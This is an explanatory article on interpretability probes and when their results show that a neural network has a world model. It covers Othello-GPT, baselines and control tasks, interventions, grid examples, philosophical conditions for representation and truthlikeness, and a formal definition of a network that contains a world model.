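# When does a probe show that a neural network has a model of the world?

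## How probes are used to look for world models

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure runs the program on examples and corrects the weights a little each time. Reading the weights reveals almost nothing about how the trained network reaches its answers. Probes are a standard way to investigate this. A probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train on the numbers a network computes as it runs, to test whether those numbers are enough to predict some fact of interest.

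Early work usually probed for grammatical facts, such as whether a word is a noun. Since about 2021 researchers have also probed for facts about what the data describe, such as which disc is on which square of a game board, and some take a good score as evidence that the network has a "world model". Ha and Schmidhuber had already used the phrase in *World Models* (2018) for a network that engineers deliberately build to simulate an environment, and on top of which they train a small controller. Researchers who use probes are instead looking for a representation of the states of the world that nobody set out to build, inside a network trained on some other task.

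### Predicting the next item

That other task is usually next-item prediction. The training data are sequences, such as sentences split into words and pieces of words, or the moves of a game. The network receives the beginning of a sequence and outputs a probability for every item that might come next. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the item that came next.

The network first turns each item in the sequence into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, with each layer computing new lists from those of the layer below, and a final step converts the last list into probabilities. The numbers in between are the network's activations. In networks of the GPT type, the design behind most language models, every position in the sequence has its own list at every layer, and that list depends only on the items up to that position. The activations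 at the tenth move of a game therefore contain only what the network has computed from the first ten moves.

In the best-known example, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained such a network on transcripts of the board game Othello. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers, each with 512 activations per position. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black and White take turns to place discs on a board of eight by eight squares, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight, unbroken line of enemy discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. Every disc in a trapped line then flips to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither side can move.

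Othello-GPT receives only the names of the squares where the players place their discs. Its vocabulary has 60 items because the four central squares are full from the start. Suppose White begins on D4 and E5, and Black on E4 and D5. Black plays C4, which traps the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White answers with C3, and D4 turns white again because it now lies on a diagonal between C3 and E5. The transcript reads "C4, C3", with no mention of D4 or of any colour, although the disc on D4 has changed colour twice.

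The board is a hidden world state because the moves determine it completely, but it never appears in the input. It also matters for the task, since the legal moves depend on where each colour is on the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

### Training and scoring a probe

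To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, so that its weights no longer change, and runs it on many sequences. The researcher records the activations at a chosen layer, along with the true state of the world at that moment. For Othello, a short program can replay the moves to supply the board. This produces a long table in which each row pairs 512 numbers with a label such as "D4 is white". The researcher then trains the probe on this table. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared a probe to a thermometer because it measures the network at some point without changing it.

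The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. If h is the list of activations, the probe's output is softmax(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b holds a constant for each answer, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An Othello square can be black, white or empty, so with 512 activations, W has 3 × 512 = 1,536 entries per square. A non-linear probe adds one or two hidden layers between the activations and the scores, so it can detect combinations of activations that a weighted sum can't. If the label is a quantity, such as latitude, the probe outputs a number.

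Researchers score the probe on cases that they held back from its training, a fifth of the total in the Othello work. For labels with a few possible values the usual score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For quantities it is often R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a true value, ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the mean of the true values. The score is 1 if every prediction is perfect, 0 if the probe always guesses the mean, and negative if it does worse than that on new cases.

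A probe's measured accuracy depends heavily on what counts as one answer. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed language models that process transcripts of a text adventure game in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. For one model, BART, the probe got every fact right for 95.2% of the entities in the game, but it got the entire situation right in only 48.7% of cases. Small errors also add up over longer sequences. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used short stories in which people carry objects from room to room. One decoder located the objects with 98.1% accuracy at single steps and got 82.8% of stories right from beginning to end.

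A probe's accuracy also means little without a baseline. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers "empty" is right for about 53% of Othello squares. Probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT are right for more than 70%, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves it was given. Alain and Bengio had earlier found a similar effect with images of handwritten digits, where the random layers of an untrained network reduced a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

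A probe can also do better than chance by relying on patterns in the data. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested a sentence representation that averages the word vectors, which discards their order. Their classifier still identified which of two words came first with 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This is probably because some words tend to come before others in English, so a classifier can often guess the order from the words alone.

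A probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself can learn as well as on what the network's activations contain. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label and train the probe again. The probe can succeed on that task only by memorising, so the gap between the real score and the random-label score, which they call selectivity, is a better guide than the real score alone. The choice of decoder made a large difference on Liu's stories. With the same frozen activations and training labels, accuracy was 46.2% when the decoder decoded each sentence separately and 98.1% when it also modelled how states change from one sentence to the next. The decoder does part of the tracking in the second case, so it would be a mistake to credit the language model with all of it.

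Even with a high score and good baselines, a simple probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the network and the probe are trained separately, and that the score is a correlation between activations and labels. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

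To test whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers usually intervene on the network's activations. They stop the computation partway, change the activations so that the probe's reading changes (for example, from white to black for one square of a game board), and run the remaining layers. If the network's output changes to suit the altered board, the later layers very probably depend on what the probe detects, or on something closely tied to it.

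### What is in dispute

There are two rough accounts of why neural networks predict as well as they do. The first is that a network trained on enough data comes to represent what the data are about, because good prediction requires it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds this view of language models. In a passage that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he describes text as "a projection of the world". The second account is that the network has learned many local regularities, each reliable in the cases it came from. Mitchell's example is a classifier of skin lesions. In its training photographs, malignant lesions appeared with a ruler more often than benign ones, and the classifier became more likely to label any picture with a ruler malignant.

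Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* discusses later work on Othello-GPT that found single units applying narrow rules, such as one about a move on A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. Any one rule may fail, but many of them together give the right board nearly every time. A probe would find the board in such a network, and a sceptic could also fairly call it a bag of heuristics.

Whether a probe has found a world model depends largely on what one expects a model to do. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who compares models of the solar system. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, with its moving parts, also shows where the planets will be later, and a gravity simulator can calculate what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Researchers mostly use probes to look for maps. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg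 (2025) deliberately require only a representation of the current state and leave out the effects of actions. They wanted a definition partly because they had watched "heated conversations where it's not clear what people are actually arguing about".

Whether a network has a world model matters in practice because a sound model should let it handle situations that its training data never contained, whereas a collection of regularities may fail without warning. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a network that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets and its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have made the detours easy. More recently, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and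 found, for every network, legal sequences of moves to which it replied with an illegal one. In most of the networks, the board that a probe recovered had no causal role in the choice of the next move.

A second reason to care is that people have started to act on probes' outputs. Google DeepMind uses probes to flag misuse of its Gemini models, and they take little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones. Numerical noise seems to be a much smaller worry. When Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the batch size and number format used to run three language models, only 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts changed. The probes were therefore consistent under these changes,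 but a consistent probe can still measure something other than the property it is named for.

### From grammar to world states

Belinkov traces the method to two papers of 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors, and in the first years researchers used it mostly for linguistic questions. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema moved towards the present use by testing hypotheses about what a network keeps track of during a computation. They trained networks to work out sums with brackets, reading one symbol at a time, and described two procedures the networks might follow. After "(8 − (5", a network that keeps a running total should hold a 3, while one that solves each bracket separately should hold a 5 and store the 8 for later. They used "diagnostic classifiers"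 to test which of these numbers the activations predicted, and the running total fitted better.

Li, Nye and Andreas then probed the activations for the situation a text describes, rather than for properties of its sentences. For example, if a chest holds only a key and the player picks up the key, they checked whether the activations encoded that the chest was now empty, even though this was never stated in the text. In the same year, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed board games as a cleaner test in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, because the true state is known exactly at every move. Instead of using a probe, they gave the network a game followed by the square a piece was about to move from, and checked whether the network predicted a square that the piece could legally reach. The Othello-GPT study combined the two approaches by using probes to read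 the state of a game board from the network's activations. Other researchers went on to look for representations of places and dates in large language models.

In work on probes, the claim that a network "has a world model" can vary greatly in strength. The strongest version is exact recovery, in which the recovered model agrees with the world on every state and rule within the stated scope. Approximate accuracy means that the recovered model differs only slightly from the world on a stated measure of error. Restricted accuracy means that the recovered model is right about selected properties, states or inputs, with nothing shown about the rest.

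## Exact, approximate and restricted accuracy

Claims of exact, approximate and restricted accuracy are each incomplete without further details. Let x be an input, such as a list of moves. Let s(x) be the true state of the world after those moves, and ŝ(x) the state a researcher recovers from the network's activations.

- **Exact recovery** means that ŝ(x) = s(x) for every x in a stated scope, such as all legal games of Othello. If the claim also covers rules, the recovered rules must give the right next state for every state and move in that scope.
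- **Approximate accuracy** means that the average of d(ŝ(x), s(x)) is below some small number. Here d is a stated measure of error, and the average runs over a stated mix of inputs.
- **Restricted accuracy** means that g(ŝ(x)) = g(s(x)) for every property g on a stated list and every x in a stated set of tested inputs. A property might be whether a given square is empty.

In practice a restricted claim is often approximate as well, as when a probe gets a single property right 98% of the time.

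Authors disagree about whether a world model must include rules. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, define world models as internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which states change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only the current state. The stricter definition is harder to test, because a wrong output may come from a wrong state or a wrong rule. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves of their chess networks and could trace some, such as moves from an empty square, to a wrong representation of the board. A diagonal rook move is more ambiguous, because the network might have the wrong piece on that square, the wrong rule for rooks, or a wrong record of the game so far.

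### One score, several systems

Suppose a walker takes steps north, south, east and west on a four-by-four grid, and over time stands on every cell equally often. A system reads the list of steps and outputs the walker's position. If we number the rows 1 to 4 from the north, the walker's row number has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25.

Suppose a system encodes only the quadrant (north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east). Its best estimate of the row is the middle of the quadrant, 1.5 or 3.5, which is always half a row out. The mean squared error is 0.25, so R² = 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.80, and the same holds for columns. Although this R² suggests a fairly good map, the system names the right cell only one time in four, because each quadrant has four cells.

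A system that outputs the correct cell nine times out of ten and a random cell otherwise would get the same R². Its mean squared error would also be 0.25, but it would output the correct cell 91% of the time.

On a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns, a system could get every column right but swap neighbouring rows, outputting row 2 when the walker is in row 1, row 1 when the walker is in row 2, and so on in pairs down the grid. It would never output the right row, but it would always be off by exactly one, so its mean squared error would be 1. Since the variance of the row is 833.25, its R² for rows would be 1 − 1/833.25, or about 0.9988.

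| System | R² for rows | Names the right cell | Answers "north half or south half?" correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrant only, 4 × 4 grid | 0.80 | 25% | 100% |
| Exact cell nine times in ten, otherwise random, 4 × 4 grid | 0.80 | 91% | 95% |
| Quadrant only, 100 × 100 grid | 0.75 | 0.04% | 100% |
| Neighbouring rows swapped, 100 × 100 grid | 0.9988 | 0% | 100% |

The system with the highest R² never identifies the right cell, and the system that usually does is the only one that makes mistakes about halves. A reader therefore can't determine from any single score which of the three claims a system supports. Even 100% in the cell column would not prove exact recovery, because the score covers only the tested walks.

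Treating each quadrant as a single state coarsens the grid. The quadrant system is always exactly right about these coarser states, so "exact" means little until an author says which states the claim is about. The same problem arises when researchers probe a language model for a city's latitude and the model may encode only the country.

A coarsening can also discard information needed to work out the next coarse state. If the walker steps south from row 1 of the small grid, they stay in the north half, but the same step from row 2 takes them into the south half. A system that stored only the quadrant could not tell these cases apart, so it could not update the quadrant correctly after each step. If it still names the right quadrant after every walk, it must use another method, such as going back over the whole list of steps. A perfect score on a coarse property is therefore weak evidence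 about how a network tracks change.

### What the network encodes and whether it is true

The systems above output a position directly. With a neural network, the researcher usually has to read the position through a probe. The probe's score then depends both on probe fidelity, which is whether the probe's output matches what the network encodes, and on whether what the network encodes is true. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar distinction for networks that scientists train on natural phenomena. They call a model reliable if its predictions match the phenomenon, and an explanation faithful if it matches the model.

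Probing makes it hard to separate a model's errors from the probe's, because researchers train probes on labels from the world. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label this false, but we don't know how a given language model classifies it, and the name may never have appeared in the model's training data. If the model classifies the statement as true and the probe detects this correctly, the probe's score goes down. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that a probe output of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't find the information.

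There is some evidence that probes pick up a network's own view. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to answers the models had generated themselves. The probes' readings helped predict whether a model would retract an answer. The paper suggests that such probes may capture what the model takes to be true, which can differ from what is true.

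A probe can also hide an error. Suppose we train a flexible probe on the activations of the row-swapping system, using the true rows as labels. The probe will learn that the pattern for "row 2" goes with row 1, and it will score 100% even though every row the system outputs is wrong. Whether the activations are also wrong depends on how the rest of the network uses them. If later layers also treat the pattern for "row 2" as a sign of row 1, then the pattern represents row 1 and the activations are correct.

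Oh and Jin argue that a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it still leave open a third question, whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. For example, a network might predict the positions of planets as well as Kepler's laws do without containing anything that corresponds to Newton's force. Measuring reliability and faithfulness doesn't require knowing the structure of the phenomenon, so answering the third question requires outside knowledge. This is a serious problem for scientists who hope to learn something new from a network. It seems less serious for Othello or a grid, where researchers already know the rules and can compare the network's behaviour with them.

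### Conditions for representation and for belief

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for a particular input.

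Harding turns each condition into an experiment. To show that the activations h carry information about a property Z, a researcher needs a probe that predicts Z from h with an average error below some threshold on new cases. The underlying quantity is mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is how much learning h reduces uncertainty about Z. On the 4 × 4 grid, the uncertainty about the cell is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Learning the quadrant removes 2 bits, and whether that is enough to meet the condition depends on the threshold.

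To show that a model uses information about a property, a researcher edits the activations so that good probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give about the same results as before. The model's output should then get worse in an expected way. In Harding's example, a model continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If an edit removes the information about singular and plural, the probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch to "was" would also make the output worse, but it would not be evidence that the model encodes grammatical number.

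To test whether the network has misrepresented something or the probe has misread it, the researcher edits the activations so that the probe's reading moves towards the true value. If the output improves, that suggests the network was at fault. Harding imagines a model that misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason, an edit towards "noun" should make the model rate the sentence as more grammatical. If the probe had misread the activations, there would be no reason to expect an improvement.

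Suppose that each quadrant of the grid has a flag of a different colour and the network has to predict which colour the walker sees. The quadrant system then meets all three of Harding's conditions for the property "quadrant". A probe can find the quadrant, erasing that information would ruin the predictions, and if the system ever put the walker in the wrong quadrant, correcting the quadrant would correct the predicted colour. The system meets these conditions without representing single cells. They therefore support a claim of restricted accuracy about one property at a time, and a researcher who wants to claim exact recovery has to show much more.

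The row-swapping system shows that the third experiment can catch occasional mistakes but may miss consistent ones. Harding's correction relies on probes that already do well on the true labels. If a network makes the same mistake every time, a flexible enough probe learns to undo it and reads the right row from the start, so there is nothing left to correct.

Some philosophers doubt that the third condition, misrepresentation, belongs on the list. Harding includes it because representations should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Allowing for error requires a fairly loose notion of information. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher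 Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p, given that state, is 1. On that account, no state could carry false information. Mutual information is looser because it requires only a correlation.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four standards for treating a representation inside a language model as a belief, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes is mostly true on topics where the model should have true beliefs. Coherence requires consistent answers, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as city locations and number sizes. Use requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output.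 Herrmann and Levinstein regard Harding's misrepresentation condition as redundant here, because anything that represents truth values can assign the wrong one.

Herrmann and Levinstein want several standards because each is weak alone. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The training sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were probably detecting some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

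The quadrant system also does well by these standards. It is accurate if the questions are about halves and quadrants, and it never puts the walker in both halves at once. One method of decoding works everywhere on the grid, and the system uses what it encodes to predict the flags. The row-swapping system is also coherent at every moment, although it is always wrong about the row. It would fail a test of coherence over time, because when the walker steps south from row 1 to row 2, the system's output moves north from row 2 to row 1. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require coherence over time. The case for requiring it seems strong for world models, since they are often meant to track change.

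### How a false model can be near the truth

A claim of approximate accuracy assumes that one false description can be closer to the truth than another. This is easy to believe in simple cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets in the solar system. There are eight, so nine and nine billion are both false, but nine is much closer to the truth. Philosophers of science also need the idea, because science seems to have made progress even though most past theories have turned out to be false. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Karl Popper, who wanted to be able to conjecture that Einstein's theory of gravity is not true but is a better approximation than Newton's.

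In the 1960s Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every truth that B implies and no falsehood that B doesn't, and does strictly better on at least one count. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory.

To prove this, suppose A is false and implies a truth t that B does not. Since A is false, it also implies some falsehood f, and therefore the falsehood "f and t". B can't imply "f and t", because it would then imply t. So A also implies a falsehood that B does not. For example, if we add "Mars is red" to "there are nine planets", we also add the falsehood "there are nine planets and Mars is red".

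Suppose instead that A avoids a falsehood g that B implies. Let f again be a falsehood that A implies. The sentence "if f, then g" counts as true in logic because f is false, and B implies it because B implies g. But A can't imply it, because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B implies a truth that A doesn't.

Tichý and others instead measured how much the world that a theory describes resembles the actual one. Suppose the weather has three features and today is hot, rainy and windy. "Cold, rainy and windy" contains one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" contains two, and "cold, dry and still" contains three. The share of squares that an Othello probe gets right is the same kind of measure.

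It is less clear how to score a description that is true but vague. Suppose the walker on the 100 × 100 grid is in the north-west. The quadrant system's description is true, but the cells it allows are on average about 17 rows and 17 columns from the right one. The row-swapping system's description is false, but it is off by only one row. If we average the distances, the false description is closer to the truth. But on a definition by the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, a false description is never closer to the truth than a true one. We should therefore not treat approximate accuracy as always stronger or always weaker than restricted accuracy.

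Miller's best-known objection is that the count of mistakes depends on the choice of variables. He calls the weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, minnesotan and arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the new vocabulary can describe every kind of weather that the old one can. Today is hot, minnesotan and arizonan in the new vocabulary, and counting mistakes in those terms reverses the ranking of the false descriptions.

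| Description | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

We can't dismiss the new terms merely because their definitions contain "if and only if", since a speaker who began with "minnesotan" would define "rainy" the same way, as "hot if and only if minnesotan".

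*The accuracy of predictions* (Miller, 1975) extended the argument to numerical predictions. Suppose the walker on the grid is at row 10, column 10. System A outputs row 11, column 11, and system B outputs row 11, column 10. Measured by row and column, A's total error is 2 and B's is 1. Now replace the column with the diagonal, defined as the row minus the column. The true position is then row 10, diagonal 0, while A's output is row 11, diagonal 0 and B's is row 11, diagonal 1. A's total error is now 1 and B's is 2, so the ranking has reversed. Othello researchers face a similar choice, since they can label a disc by its colour or by whether it belongs to the player about to move.

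One of the two main replies to Miller is that some variables are better than others because they match real divisions in nature, as "rainy" presumably does and "minnesotan" does not. The difficulty is knowing which variables these are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there might be evidence, for instance about which variables take part in genuine causal relations.

The other reply is that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are close to it. "Cold, rainy and windy" differs from the truth in one respect and "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan" differs in three, so they can't be the same possibility. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that two groups of researchers could study the same weather in different vocabularies and have no common standard for which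 group was closer to the truth.

On the grid, the causal version of the first reply works quite well. The walker moves one cell at a time to the north, south, east or west, so the error by row and column is the number of steps from the output to the true position. The error by row and diagonal doesn't correspond to anything the walker does. Many worlds that researchers probe for have rules of this sort, which give a reason to prefer one measure of error. It is less obvious which variables to prefer for a language model's representation of history or of people. The network's own variables may not help either. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that learned representations often don't correspond to the natural variables of the system the network has learned about.

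Miller's objection does not apply to exact recovery. If a system gets every row and column right, it also gets every diagonal right, and an error of zero stays zero in any equivalent set of variables. Only claims of approximate accuracy need a defence of their measure.

### Matching the world or serving a task

How much a network has to get right also depends on what a world model is for. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two views. On the realist view, the world has a structure of its own, and a model is better the more closely it matches that structure. Models should therefore become more alike as they improve, and differences between them are signs of incomplete learning. On the pragmatist view, a model should capture the differences that matter for the system's goals. A hunting tiger needs to know where its prey is and what actions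 it can take, but it does not need to simulate every particle. Two models could then differ greatly and both be good. Bosch and colleagues prefer the pragmatist view for the study of brains.

Machine-learning researchers may lean the same way, though there is little evidence. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, classified five influential papers by their implicit philosophy. Three treated learned structures as useful constructions, and none treated them as structures that exist in nature. One person classified all five papers.

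A pragmatist would say the quadrant system is fine as long as its task is to predict the four flags, while a realist would object that it lacks most of the grid. The disagreement matters in practice when the task changes. If every cell gets its own flag, the quadrant system fails, while a system with the full grid only needs to learn the new colours. So researchers who want to know whether a network will cope with new situations should also test some properties that the training task never rewarded.

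Even a complete match with the world's states may leave out the best explanation of what happens. Gupta and Pruthi discuss a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which a huge arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. For the input 641, a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this, but the best explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any domino. One could add "641 is prime" to the model as another state. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if researchers can add any abstract concept in this way, the idea of a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute. The example also shows that recovery is exact only relative to the list of states someone has chosen.

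### When a test is too permissive

A test supports a claim only to the extent that networks without the claimed structure would fail it. For each test below, we therefore name a rival explanation, estimate how often a network that fits that explanation would pass, and compare this with how often a network with the claimed model would pass.

Suppose a network with the claimed model would pass 99% of the time and a network that fits the rival explanation would pass 97%. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability of the claimed model from 50% to 50.5%, which is almost no evidence. A failure would be stronger evidence, since it would lower the probability to 25%. If the rival's pass rate were only 10%, a pass would raise the probability to 91%.

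More tests of the same kind add evidence slowly. If the claimed model would pass each test 99% of the time and the rival 97%, it takes about 34 passes in a row to make the claimed model twice as likely as the rival. Even that assumes the results are independent, and they often aren't, because a rival that can answer one question can usually answer similar ones.

Whether a test is too permissive depends on the claim. Asking whether the walker is in the north or south half can't show that a system encodes the exact cell, because the quadrant system also passes every time. But if the claim is only that the system encodes something about the walker's position, the alternative to rule out is guessing. A system that guesses would get ten such questions right about once in a thousand attempts, so ten correct answers are strong evidence for this weaker claim.

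Other papers make similar proposals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) asks researchers to compare what a claim implies with what their method can establish. The two can differ when the evidence is correlational but the claim is causal, or when several models fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs because the analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper argues that findings about networks need to be compared with what one would see if there were nothing to find, and that anyone who claims to have found a network's true algorithm needs evidence that rules out other algorithms. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers who use a claim about a network's internals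 to debug the network need clear criteria for success or failure and interventions with predictable effects.

Estimating how often the rival would pass is usually the hardest step. We can calculate it for the grid, but for a real network, researchers may have to build the rival and run the test on it. Testing untrained networks and training probes on random labels are simple versions of this. A comparison also covers only the rivals that somebody has thought of. A network might pass for some other reason, so a test may turn out to be less strict than it seems.

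## A formal definition of a network that contains a world model

Harding's conditions and the standards for belief apply to one property or proposition at a time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a model of a whole situation, and their definition formalizes the usual practice of probing. They look only at what happens inside a network and do not treat good performance as sufficient. For example, a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

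### The basic equation

The definition starts with a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into the network's input. The inputs form a space X. Researchers then cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, f₁, turns an input into activations in a space Z, and the second part, f₂, turns those activations into an output in a space Y. The world model M is a simplified version of the world. A function φ₁ gives the simplified state directly from the world, and a probe g reads it from the activations. The network contains the world model if

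φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circles mean that we apply the functions from right to left. We can get from W to M directly or through the observation, the network and the probe, and both routes must lead to the same state.

In the main example, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then used the units to classify film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. A threshold on one unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

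| Symbol | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|
| W | The reviewers, with their feelings, and everything else behind the reviews |
| α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | The text so far |
| f₁ | The calculations that set the values of the units |
| Z | The values of the units |
| f₂ | The calculations that turn those values into a prediction |
| Y | The next character |
| M | The writer's sentiment |
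| φ₁ | A person's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | The value of one particular unit |

Checking the equation requires only a label for each review, so we can use the definition even though nobody could write down this W or this α mathematically.

### Why the functions must be simple

Without limits on g and φ₁, every network would contain a world model. We could pick any unit as the probe and define φ₁ as that unit's response to the world, and the equation would be true by definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require φ₁ to come from a class of simple functions. For worlds that nobody can describe mathematically, they suggest using functions that a person can reasonably understand, but admit that this class is vague.

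The probe g must also be simple, for example a linear function or the value of a single unit, but for a different reason. A powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself, as the decoder did on Liu's stories. If it computed the sentiment from activations that merely preserve the text, its success would mostly be evidence about the text.

Researchers have to fix both classes before the experiment. Otherwise they could enlarge the class of probes until one succeeded, or redefine M until it fitted the activations.

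### Models that were already in the data or the task

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result as the probe. In symbols, the matching class of functions on X contains no h such that h = g ∘ f₁. If every walk on the grid starts in the same cell, the walker's row is the starting row plus the number of steps south minus the number of steps north. This is a linear function of the list of steps, so a linear probe could compute the row from that list without the network. In Othello, whether a square is empty depends only on whether its name has appeared in the transcript (apart from the four central squares, which are never empty). The colour of a disc is a better target, because it depends on how later moves flip it.

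The definition comes with two warnings about such cases, which are easy to miss in practice. The first is that a linear compression of counts of how often words occur near each other in a large body of text already gives a rough model of many things, including geography. Researchers have found that the activations of language models encode the locations of places, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think more work is needed to show that this model is learned.

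The condition doesn't quite fit this case, however. A language model receives the word "Lyon" without any counts. The counts describe the training data, so the network must have stored something like them in its weights. On a strict reading, the map is therefore learned, even if the network learned little more than a compressed table of counts.

The other warning concerns dynamical systems, such as a pendulum or the weather, in which the present state determines the next one. Suppose the state has n dimensions and we measure only one number at each moment. In 1981, the mathematician Floris Takens published a proof that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements is enough to reconstruct the state. Each state gives a different window, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions, so the windows form a distorted copy of the system.

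A weight on a spring is a simple case. Its state has two dimensions, position x and velocity v. Suppose it oscillates at a fixed frequency ω and we record only its position, once every τ seconds. The velocity is then

v(t) = ω [x(t) cos ωτ − x(t − τ)] / sin ωτ

Takens's theorem guarantees a reconstruction from five measurements, but two are enough here. The formula is linear in the measurements, so a linear probe could find the velocity in the raw input. Finding the velocity in the activations of a network trained on these positions would therefore not be good evidence that it has a world model.

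The theorem's conditions are mild, but it can fail without them. According to *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021), most ways of measuring a system work if the spacing of the measurements doesn't line up with too many of the system's cycles. The formula for the spring fails if τ is half a period, because sin ωτ is then zero. The choice of measurement can also cause a failure. If we record the height of a pendulum instead of its angle, a swing and its mirror image produce the same numbers.

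For most systems, the reconstruction in Takens's theorem is not linear. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to treating a distorted copy of the state in the activations as evidence of a world model. It is a weaker objection if a linear probe can read the state from the activations but not from the input, since the network has then done some of the computation needed to recover the state.

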